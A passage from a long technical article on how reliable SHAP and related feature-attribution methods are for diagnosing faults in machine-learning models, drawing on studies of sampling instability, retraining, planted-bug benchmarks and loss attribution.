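| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

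On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explaining the same prediction twice produced a different top feature about three times out of seven. All five runs agreed on the top feature for only 32 percent of the test rows. Across the five models and three ways of sampling the background, the top three features differed in 10 to 65 percent of pairs of runs, so the amount of change depends a good deal on the model.

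On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature is much more stable than the top three as a whole. Hwang and colleagues identified the feature with the largest average absolute SHAP value over the five runs. On these two datasets, that feature ranked first in about 96 to 97 percent of the individual runs, compared with 70 percent on Give Me Some Credit. Most of the changes in their top three are therefore in second and third place.

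Choosing the background more carefully helps only in some cases. Compress then explain (CTE) picks 100 training rows that match the distribution of the full training set as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with a different leading feature from 42.9 to 32.0 percent. On German Credit and Diabetes, the share was slightly higher with CTE than with random rows.

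Some of the experiment's results give a good indication of whether background sampling or coalition sampling caused the changes, although it was not designed to separate the two. Three of the datasets have only eight or ten features, so Kernel SHAP could run every coalition, and the changes there should come almost entirely from the background. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows of Diabetes as the background, the disagreement disappeared. German Credit has 16 features, which gives 65,536 coalitions, and the estimator tried at most 1,024 of them. With all 790 training rows as the background, the top three features still differed in roughly 9 to 13 percent of pairs of runs for the two neural networks. Coalition sampling is the likely cause, since every run had the same background.

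The instability can be worse with more features. In another test, on heart-rhythm data with 278 features, the leading feature changed in 34 to 38 percent of pairs and the top three changed in about 80 percent. Both kinds of sampling probably contributed.

Using more background rows reduces this variation. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing their number from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49 to 19 percent. Averaging several runs has the same effect, at least when the estimator covers every coalition. The average of five runs with 100 rows each equals one run with all 500, because the value function is an average over background rows and SHAP values are linear in the value function. The sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes about four times as much computation.

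Repeated runs show how large the error is. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the median and range of each feature's attribution over several runs, and how often the feature appears in the top three.

### Repeatable backgrounds and confident predictions

Another way to make explanations more stable is to replace the random background rows with cluster centres. K-Means sorts the training rows into 100 groups of similar cases. The software then averages each group and rounds each value to the nearest one that occurs in the data, which gives one background row per group. Different runs find similar groups, so the SHAP values hardly change.

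Attributions computed from group averages can be the same on every run and still be far from the values that the full training data would give, because a model's output for an average customer may differ from its average output over customers. Suppose a group contains four customers with 0, 0, 0 and 8 late payments, and a model returns 1 for anyone with more than five and 0 otherwise. The model's average output over the group is 0.25. The group's average is 2 late payments, which the procedure rounds to the nearest observed value, 0, and the model returns 0 for that value.

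Hwang and colleagues compared each explanation with one that used the full training set as its background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from this reference in 89 percent of comparisons with K-Means, 16 percent with CTE and 6 percent with random rows. They point out that the K-Means values may be correct for the compressed background. But an engineer who assumes that these values describe the training population would often look at the wrong features.

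Fixing the random seed or saving one random background makes the run repeatable, but any error in that particular draw will be in every explanation.

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, than for confident ones, with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the confident predictions had the less stable explanations for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest a reason but did not test it separately. Only 6.7 percent of the borrowers in this dataset defaulted, so a confident prediction is usually a low probability close to the average, which leaves only a small difference to divide among the features. If three features have SHAP values of 0.012, 0.011 and 0.010, a sampling error of 0.002 can put them in any order.

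Attributions can also be unstable when the predicted probability is high. The FT-Transformer gave one applicant in German Credit a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. Two of the five runs had no top-three features in common for this applicant, and the feature "number of existing credits" ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

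### Retraining with correlated features

When Hwang and colleagues retrained the models with new seeds and kept the explainer's settings fixed, the attributions also changed. Retraining generally changed them more than a new background did on German Credit and Diabetes, but less on the two larger datasets. This is plausible, since a small training set leaves more room for models that fit equally well but work differently.

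Correlated features make such differences more likely. In the earlier example, where one quantity was recorded twice in different units, the models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ always gave the same output, but x₁ had the larger SHAP value in the first model and x₂ in the second.

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this observation into a theorem. It is a preprint by three independent researchers, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads. They consider a feature's overall importance in a model, such as the average size of its SHAP values over many predictions, and ask whether a ranking of features can have three properties:

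- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: it decides the order of every pair.

Suppose training can produce two models in which a pair of features has opposite orders of importance, like the two models above. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say x₁. If the ranking is stable, it also puts x₁ first for the second model, where x₂ is more important, so it is not faithful to that model. If the ranking puts x₂ first instead, it is not faithful to the first model.

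The proof is valid, and the researchers also checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. However, the result follows largely from the definition of stability, which requires a ranking to be the same for all models. Such a ranking cannot match two models that disagree. The proof assumes that retraining can produce such models, but in practice it matters how often this happens.

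It is reasonable to expect two correlated features to swap ranks between training runs if they are interchangeable and training involves randomness, but correlation alone does not guarantee it. The researchers trained 50 XGBoost models on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a set of cell nucleus measurements. Largest perimeter and largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48 percent of the comparisons between models. Mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order differed in only 2 percent, because one is clearly more important than the other. If training has no random component, rerunning it on the same data gives the same model and the same ranking.

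Their more specific predictions are less reliable. For boosted trees, they derive that the feature chosen first should appear in 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as an equally informative feature whose correlation with it is ρ. At ρ = 0.9 the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but in their own tests the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They attribute the difference to trees of finite depth extracting only some of the information in a feature.

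They also surveyed 77 public datasets and report unstable rankings in 68 percent of them. They regard this as a lower bound because the survey had only a 32 percent chance of detecting instability at the 10 percent threshold. But they acknowledge that the results may also be inflated, because in most of their experiments a new seed also changed which rows were used for training and testing. When they kept the split fixed on the breast cancer data, the share of feature pairs that changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons fell from 37 to 23 percent. It seems safe to conclude that unstable rankings are common, but not that they affect most features in a typical dataset.

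One remedy is to train many models with different seeds and average the importance scores. Interchangeable features then get similar averages, and the analyst reports them as tied. On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed order from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. Recomputing SHAP on resampled data for a single model left the rate at 16–19 percent, because resampling doesn't address differences between models.

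Some pairs of features need more than 25 models. For the largest perimeter and largest area in the breast cancer data, the rate was still 30 percent with 25 models. It was zero with 50, but only 50 models were trained, so there may have been only one average and nothing to compare it with. By the paper's formula, bringing the rate for this pair down to 5 percent would take about 120 models.

Training 25 models takes 25 times as much work as training one. The researchers also propose a staged version that starts with five models and adds more only if some pairs remain doubtful. They calculate that this needs about 12 models on average, although they describe the work as roughly eight times that of training a single model.

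A more basic drawback of averaging for diagnosis is that the average describes the models that training tends to produce, while the errors come from the particular model in use. If the random seed has made that model depend heavily on one unreliable feed, the average may hide the problem. The researchers recommend that someone debugging a deployed model report its own SHAP values, with a warning about their instability, alongside the average.

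### Averages over many predictions

Overall rankings can be quite stable as long as the model stays the same. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-Table*, trained random forests on seven regression datasets and ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values. They compared rankings based on only 50 explained rows with rankings based on up to 600, over 20 random splits of each dataset. The top five features overlapped by 92 to 100 percent on average, and the rank correlation between the two sets of importance scores was at least 0.96. (Two of the datasets have no more than five usable features, so a perfect overlap there means nothing.)

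This is consistent with the other two studies. Kim and colleagues varied the number of predictions they explained and used a single trained model in each comparison. Averaging over 50 predictions also smooths out many of the fluctuations that Hwang and colleagues found in individual explanations. An on-call engineer may therefore get a dependable overall ranking from a fairly small sample of recent predictions.

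A small sample can still miss a fault. If the fault affects one prediction in a hundred, a random sample of 50 has about a 60 percent chance of containing no affected predictions. A stable ranking from such a sample would describe only how the model normally works.

### Switching the attribution method

Changing the explanation method can alter attributions as much as retraining the model. Hwang and colleagues credit Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors with introducing the "disagreement problem", in which different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Their 2024 work took a practitioner's perspective and included measures of agreement among the top-ranked features, which are what users mostly look at.

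More recent results show that the problem extends to methods based on the same Shapley formula. Kim and colleagues applied six of them to neural networks and compared each method's top five features with those from ordinary SHAP. On the Air Quality, Bike Sharing and California Housing datasets, the average overlap ranged from 52 to 92 percent. Conditional SHAP had the lowest overlap on all three, though on Bike Sharing it tied with a method that accounts for interactions between pairs of features.

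Some of this disagreement may be sampling error, but much of it is expected because the methods divide different quantities among the features. One of the six, SAGE, divides the model's predictive performance. Another, Shapley effects, comes from sensitivity analysis and divides the variance of the output. A feature can change the output a lot without making the predictions more accurate, so disagreement between SHAP and SAGE is not in itself a sign that the model is broken.

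A simpler method can be less stable than SHAP. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when the values of one feature are shuffled. *The Attribution Impossibility* tested both methods on the breast cancer data. With permutation importance, 91 percent of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons between retrained models, compared with 41 percent with SHAP.

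### Comparing two explanations during an incident

Suppose the bank's engineer finds that the device feature dominated yesterday's explanations and the address dominates today's. Before she looks for a fault in either feed, she has to check that both sets of explanations used the same model file, background rows, attribution method and estimator settings. A quick test is to explain one of yesterday's payments again with today's system. Because the input is the same, a change in its attribution larger than the normal variation between repeated runs comes from the model or the explanation software.

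An analyst comparing attributions from two days needs to know how much they normally vary between runs. Five runs per payment, each with a new background sample, give a rough estimate of this spread. A difference between the two days is worth investigating only if it is clearly larger than the spread. For a model like the FT-Transformer on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, a single change in the top-ranked feature would not be evidence of a fault.

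For the comparison, she should use the same background rows on both days, so that an unlucky draw affects both explanations similarly. These rows should date from before the incident, because a background drawn from corrupted payments can reduce the broken feature's SHAP value to zero. Setting the random seed does not always make a run repeatable. Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed setting does not control all of the coalition sampling when there are too many coalitions to run them all.

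Retraining the model between runs may change the SHAP values of correlated features for no important reason. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends reporting a total for each group of correlated features. In the example of the quantity recorded twice, the total is the same for both models, so it does not show which model would be affected more if the feed for x₁ failed.

When the old model is still available, the engineer can explain the same payment with both models, using the same background rows. Because SHAP values are linear, subtracting the old values from the new ones gives the SHAP values of the change in score. In the example, the SHAP value of x₁ falls from 20 to 2 and that of x₂ rises from 1 to 19. These changes add up to zero because the score is the same, but they show that the new model relies mainly on x₂ instead of x₁.

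## Experiments in which the fault is known

Repeated runs can tell an engineer that her SHAP values are stable, but stable values may still lead her to the wrong component. With a real error, she can only check this after she has found the fault some other way. Researchers avoid the problem by planting a fault themselves, or by generating data whose structure they know, and then checking whether the attributions lead to it. (Bilodeau and colleagues also knew the right answers in their experiments, but they asked how networks respond to changed inputs and planted no faults.)

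It is surprisingly hard to say what a correct attribution would be in such an experiment. In an example from Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital does not. Most images that show cancer come from the centre, so a network could predict cancer by looking for the stamp. But it could also have learned to recognise tumours, and then an attribution that ignores the stamp is correct. Researchers have dealt with this in four ways:

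- They train a model on data with a planted signal and then test whether it uses the signal, for example by adding the stamp to other images and counting how many predictions change.
- They make the labels random apart from the planted signal, so that a model can be accurate only by using it.
- They write the model by hand, so that they know how it works.
- They treat the formula that generated the data as the truth and assume that the trained model matches it.

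Using the data-generating formula is the easiest of these but the least reliable, because a model can be accurate without having learned that formula.

### Four bugs in image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2020. They planted four bugs: a spurious background and wrong labels in the training data, randomised weights in the model, and input from the wrong domain. They tested 15 attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Attributions for images are heat maps, so they compared them using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look. It is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

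To test a spurious background, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only the backgrounds, the network still chose the animal paired with each one 97 percent of the time. The researchers then compared each heat map with the one they would expect if the network looked only at the background. Average similarity over 190 images ranged from 0.78, for Kernel SHAP, to 0.98. When the expected map instead gave all parts of the background equal weight, Kernel SHAP scored 0.58 and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1.

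Zhou and colleagues dispute the standard used for scoring. A model they trained on the same data was accurate when shown only the backgrounds and also when shown only the animals. An attribution that highlights the animal may therefore also be right, and a low score doesn't prove that a method failed. The high scores still suggest that someone looking at these heat maps would have seen the background highlighted.

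Attributions were of little use for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the training labels. For individual training images, they then compared the heat map from a model trained with the image's correct label with the heat map from a model trained with the wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. The heat maps may well have been accurate, since a network can use the same parts of an image whichever label it has learned for it. Ranking training examples by how strongly each one influences the model's prediction for that same example worked better in a small trial. For 50 mislabelled examples, someone would have had to check an average of 11 percent of the training set.

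For the model bug, the researchers took a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Guided Backpropagation and several similar methods, which alter how gradients flow backwards through a network, produced almost the same heat maps as before, so they cannot reveal this fault. LIME and SHAP were among the methods that responded better. However, a network with random top layers makes absurd predictions, so nobody would need an attribution to notice the fault.

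The test with input from the wrong domain used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The researchers compared explanations from a model trained on clothes with those from three models trained on handwritten digits, birds and dogs, and ImageNet photos. For Kernel SHAP, the heat maps from the three wrong-domain models had similarities of 0.41, 0.72 and 0.38 to those from the right model, but the pixel rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.07. Someone who looked only at the heat maps could think that a wrong-domain model was working normally, while comparing the rankings would reveal the fault. But an engineer who suspects this fault seldom has a model trained on the right domain to compare with.

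Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, more than 80 percent of whom had some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photos, the model's predictions and heat maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, but not SHAP. They then rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was for sale.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
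|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained with a fixed background for each breed | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The ratings in the table are medians. Participants rejected the model with random labels, but said this was mainly because its predictions were wrong. The model with fixed backgrounds was harder to judge because its test photos had the same backgrounds as its training photos. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted unexpected areas, yet some still recommended the model. Everyone saw heat maps, so the study does not show how much they contributed. A person who sees every beagle in front of a canyon might become suspicious even without a heat map.

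### Signals that the investigator does not suspect

In the bird experiment, the researchers knew that the background was the problem and scored the heat maps accordingly. An engineer who inherits a model usually doesn't know its faults. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-rays.

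They planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs, each tied to one class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on a signal, they added it to images from other classes. They called the model spurious if it then assigned more than 85 percent of those images to the signal's class, and normal if the figure was below 10 percent for every signal. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but again not SHAP.

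On images with the tag, the spurious models' heat maps highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to a map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look.

The methods also produced false positives. When the researchers showed tagged images to normal models, which ignore the tag, the heat maps still resembled the tag-only map, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 for the hand X-rays. An engineer therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the model uses it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some methods are prone to such false positives.

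To imitate an engineer who does not know about the tag, the researchers explained images without it. A method would be useless here if the heat maps of spurious and normal models looked the same. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers' own scale counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the heat maps did differ for those three methods. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal, which is reasonable for an engineer at work. She has only one model, and even if she had a normal one for comparison, two sound models trained from different seeds can also have different attributions. A difference on untagged images would therefore not lead her to look for a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure detection of unknown signals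 and concludes that some explanations may be effective.

A second user study, with 200 participants, tested the effect of prior knowledge directly. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps. Others saw the most influential training examples, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has named. A control group saw only the predictions. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model, and these are the medians:

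| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants shown SmoothGrad were less confident in the spurious model than those shown only predictions, but they did not reject it. The only group that rejected it received both a warning and TCAV, which requires the user to name the suspected signal in advance.

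### Forcing a model to use the planted signal

Zhou and colleagues included SHAP in an experiment designed so that the correct attribution was much less open to dispute. They collected 1,200 photos for each of several bird species, paired species that are easily confused, and assigned the labels at random so that no feature of the birds could predict them. They then altered the photos with a positive label by blurring part of the image, changing its brightness, shifting its colours, adding noise or stamping it with a watermark.

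A model that does not use the alteration would average 50 percent accuracy. About 70 of the 100 trained models scored above 95 percent, which is practically impossible by luck on a test set of 200 photos. These models must have used the altered region, so nearly all of the attribution should fall inside it.

SHAP did better in the test than the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. On average, it placed 69 percent of its attribution in the altered region. That region covered an average of 40 percent of the image, so a random heat map would have placed about 40 percent of its attribution there. The result depended strongly on the kind of alteration, and SHAP worked better on large watermarks, which people can see without help, than on small ones.

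The heat maps were also better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. The model classified a photo as negative because it had no watermark, so the correct explanation is the empty area where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues point out that methods such as LIME, which hide parts of the image, can easily cover a watermark but cannot easily create one. A broken data feed often causes the same difficulty, since the fault may be a missing value.

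They then made the labels partly predictable from the birds. If r is the share of photos that keep their original label, a model without access to the watermark can reach an accuracy of at most r (for r of 0.5 or more). Dividing the accuracy of a near-perfect model between the watermark and the rest of the image by Shapley's rule gives the watermark a share of at least

$$1.5 - r$$

so at r = 0.8 it should receive at least 70 percent. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as r rose, as one would expect, but there was no such trend for the other alterations. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying. It is weaker evidence than the test with random labels, because SHAP divides individual predictions and the bound comes from dividing accuracy.

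### Tables with a known structure

These early experiments used images, but most SHAP users work with tables. Newer benchmarks cover tables, and some use models built without training. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, and compare the attributions with what the network computes. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers write for individual functions.

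In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores, so these features do not affect the prediction. A method that explains the probabilities should therefore assign them zero. If an engineer uses SHAP to explain the raw score of one class, the same features correctly receive a non-zero value, which she could easily mistake for an influence on the decision. Other tests cover features that cancel one another and features for which zero is a meaningful value, such as heart rate. Lee and colleagues report that their tests exposed a discrepancy in the implementation of a popular attribution library, so the explanation software itself can be at fault.

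Many benchmarks instead derive the correct attributions from the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 5,000 rows and 20 features, trains a neural network on each, and compares the network's attributions with values from the formula that produced the labels. For some of the tables, the benchmark multiplies each input by the slope of that formula and counts the result as the correct attribution. SHAP measures a different quantity, so even a perfectly computed SHAP value can count as an error. For example, if the formula is x², the background has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is 1, then the input times the slope is 2, but the SHAP value is 0.

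*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, reports a larger simulation. Cickovic and Serafino generated tables with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features are independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. On each table they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots (which show how the average prediction changes with one feature). They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by true weights, and repeated everything 500 times.

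With independent features, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no true weight rose into the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino take this as evidence that the methods misrepresent the models. But they take the true ranking from the weights that generated the data, and a trained model may use different ones. Suppose the outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁. A model might learn 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and predict nearly as well. SHAP would then give x₂ a substantial share of the attribution, which counts as an error in the simulation even though it describes the model correctly.

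The results for linear regression could help separate errors in what the model learned from errors in how SHAP explains it. In a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, even when features are correlated. With 50,000 rows, the regression should estimate the weights accurately unless the noise is very large or some features are almost duplicates. If its SHAP ranking still differs much from the true one, the likely causes are inaccurate weights, weights that are nearly equal, or features measured on different scales. A more direct check would be to change each feature, rerun the trained model and compare the SHAP ranking with the measured effects.

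The simulation does support the narrower warning that someone who uses SHAP to learn what drives a real-world outcome can go badly wrong even when correlations are modest, whether the error comes from the model or the explanation. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related features, reporting attributions for the groups, and examining how structured changes to the inputs affect the output.

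### Words, prompts and internal features

For language models, a feature is usually a token (a word or part of a word) or a longer piece of the prompt. Researchers can judge token attributions by comparing them with the words that people mark as evidence, but this is a poor test because a model may rely on words that no person would choose. Sarpong and Commey report that even methods that score well on other measures often fail this comparison.

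They consider a protocol by Jasmijn Bastings and co-authors more informative. Bastings's team plants particular words in the training texts as shortcuts to the label, confirms that the trained model uses them, and checks whether the attributions rank those words near the top. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of that work, how well a method does depends on the task, the kind of shortcut and the dataset. A good result in one setting is therefore not a reason to trust the method in another.

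*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) applies Shapley values to language models. It adds irrelevant pieces, some random and some realistic, to prompts for programming tasks and tests whether they receive low attributions. But a piece that is irrelevant to the task may still influence the model, in which case a high attribution is correct. The test needs a separate check that the model's output stays the same without the added piece.

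*TabSHAP* (2026) fine-tunes a language model with 8 billion parameters on table rows written out as text, including census records with 14 features. It samples at most 800 of the 16,384 possible coalitions for each record. It uses SHAP values from XGBoost, a different model trained on the same kind of data, as a "proxy ground truth". If the two sets of values agree, both models may be using the same features, but the language model could also be right for other reasons, and the agreement cannot show which is the case.

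Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked attributions by intervening in a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these directions as features because many seem to correspond to recognisable concepts.

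Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at one of the model's layers. They trained two simple classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. The classifiers were right 76 and 74 percent of the time. Xie and Al-Moubayed then computed SHAP values for 2,000 sentences, using 100 background sentences. Finally, they took 116 features, increased each one inside GPT-2, and measured how this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

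Features with larger average SHAP values tended only weakly to have larger effects (rank correlation 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural network). In smaller tests with 20 features at a time, repeated over ten random selections, no correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP agreed much more closely with two gradient-based methods than with the measured effects (correlations among the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80). Agreement between attribution methods is therefore little evidence that they are right.

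The average SHAP values did not predict whether a feature pushes GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". For the linear classifier, this failure is little evidence against SHAP. The average signed SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its averages in the 2,000 sentences and in the background. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the size and sign of that difference are mostly due to chance. The SHAP values of individual sentences do not have this problem and predicted the direction somewhat better, but the correlation among active features was only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

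Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect, using 100 pairs of sentences. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word. They measured how well the attributions distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that most of these features are zero in most sentences, so once the word is deleted, its features look like the background and SHAP has nothing to attribute to them. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness with missing watermarks.

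The study used SHAP to explain the classifiers but measured the effects of interventions on GPT-2, so a correct explanation could score badly if a classifier uses features that don't affect GPT-2's next-word predictions. The researchers chose this design to test claims about the language model. They also caution that the attributions concern only the last token of each sentence, that 116 features are too few to rule out modest effects, and that they set the size of the intervention using a different measure from the one they used to judge it. They tested only one model, one layer and one task, and nobody knows whether the results carry over to current models, which are far larger.

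### Which planted faults the attributions revealed

| Planted fault | What the attributions revealed | What the investigator needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Visible spurious signal, such as a tag or background | Usually the right region, with false alarms | What to suspect, and which images contained it |
| Blurred background | Little, and not reliably | Even knowing the signal did not help |
| Wrong training labels | Almost nothing | Attributions were similar whichever label was used |
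| Randomised weights | A change with some methods, none with others | Nothing, since the predictions were visibly wrong |
| Input from the wrong domain | Different numbers but often similar pictures | How a suitable model would explain the same input |
| Missing watermark or deleted word | Much less than for an added one | That something should have been there |

Attributions worked best when the investigator already had a specific suspicion and an example that contained the suspected signal. Engineers often have such suspicions, so attributions are still useful. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on it, by training a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights that feature.

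A dry run of an input fault does not require training a model. The engineer at the bank could take payments from a normal day, mark every device as new, and compute SHAP values with the usual background data. The average SHAP value of the device feature would rise from 0 to 0.325, so she would know that a failed device table shows up in her attributions. The dry run would not help her distinguish a failed table from a rush of customers with new phones, because the model receives the same inputs in both cases.

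## Attributing the error instead of the prediction

Shapley's formula can divide any quantity among any set of players, given a value for each coalition of players. Several methods use it to divide the size of the error or a drop in accuracy instead of the prediction. Some also replace the features with other players, such as the processes that generate the data. These quantities are closer to what the engineer wants to know, but they require information that SHAP does not, some of which arrives weeks after the prediction or never.

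### Dividing the loss among the features

Loss attribution keeps the features as players but changes the value function. The software runs the model on the same mixed rows as for SHAP, but calculates the loss of each output against the case's true outcome and averages these losses. A feature with a positive value increased the error, and one with a negative value reduced it.

Suppose the bank measures error by log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. The blocked payment scored 0.9. If it was legitimate, p is 0.1 and the loss is 2.303. If it was fraudulent, p is 0.9 and the loss is only 0.105. With the original background data, the four coalitions have these values:

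| Known features | Expected loss if legitimate | Expected loss if fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.857 | 1.305 |
| a = 1 | 1.609 | 0.308 |
| b = 1 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 2.303 | 0.105 |

If the payment was legitimate, revealing the new device first raises the expected loss by 0.752, and revealing it after the address raises it by 1.099. The device's contribution to the loss is the average of the two, +0.925, and the same calculation gives +0.520 for the address. If the payment was fraudulent, the device contributes −1.048 and the address −0.152, because both features helped the model detect the fraud.

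The signs depend entirely on the label, which nobody has when the bank blocks the payment. The engineer could replace the label with the model's own score, giving the fraudulent case a weight of 0.9 and the legitimate case 0.1. The contributions would then be −0.851 and −0.085, but these values only restate the model's confidence in its prediction.

Even with the label, a single error reveals little about the fault. The contributions are +0.925 and +0.520 under all six possible explanations for the blocked payment, because the recorded outcome is "legitimate" in each.

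Averages over many labelled payments are more useful. Assume that the model's scores are well calibrated on a normal day, and compare that day with three others on which every payment reaches the model with a = 1:

| What happened | Average SHAP value of the device feature | Its average contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 0 | −0.585 |
| Every device is new, and fraud is as common as it usually is with new devices | 0.325 | −0.594 |
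| The device table failed, so familiar devices look new | 0.325 | −0.008 |
| Everyone with a familiar device bought a new phone and is as honest as before | 0.325 | −0.008 |

The SHAP value rises by the same amount on all three unusual days, but the loss attribution distinguishes the first, when the device feature is as useful as before, from the other two, when it is almost worthless. With 100 labelled payments, the average contribution has a sampling error of about 0.09, so the engineer would not need many labels to notice the difference. The labelled payments would have to be representative, though, and a bank often learns whether a blocked payment was legitimate only if the customer complains.

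The last two rows have the same inputs and the same outcomes, so no method that uses only the model, its inputs and the labels can tell them apart.

### A planted error in hospital data

Scott Lundberg and co-authors ran the best-known test of loss attribution in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), first released as the preprint *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). They simulated deploying a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, training it on one year of records and running it on the next three. Partway through the simulated deployment, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of bug in feature code.

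The swap was not visible in the model's overall loss, probably because the room affects only a small part of the total error. But a plot of the room 6 feature's contribution to the loss over time clearly showed when the swap began.

The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not planted. The feature for general anaesthesia briefly raised the loss, which they traced to a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, lowered the loss at first but gradually began to raise it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for the disorder took. In each case the plot showed which feature was affected and when, and people then had to find the cause in the hospital's records.

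Lundberg's team compared loss attribution with the usual practice of monitoring the overall loss and perhaps some input statistics, but not with monitoring the SHAP values of the predictions. The test therefore does not show that monitoring those values would have missed the swap. There is some reason to expect that it would have. If the two rooms are equally busy, room 6 appears in the inputs as often as before and gets similar SHAP values, and only the actual durations no longer match the predictions. Three examples are also too few to show how often such plots would raise false alarms, which matters when a team monitors many features.

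The hospital gets each label as soon as the procedure ends, so an engineer could see a change in the loss attributions within days or even hours. A bank that waits for chargebacks can use loss attribution only in later review.

### Changed mechanisms as players

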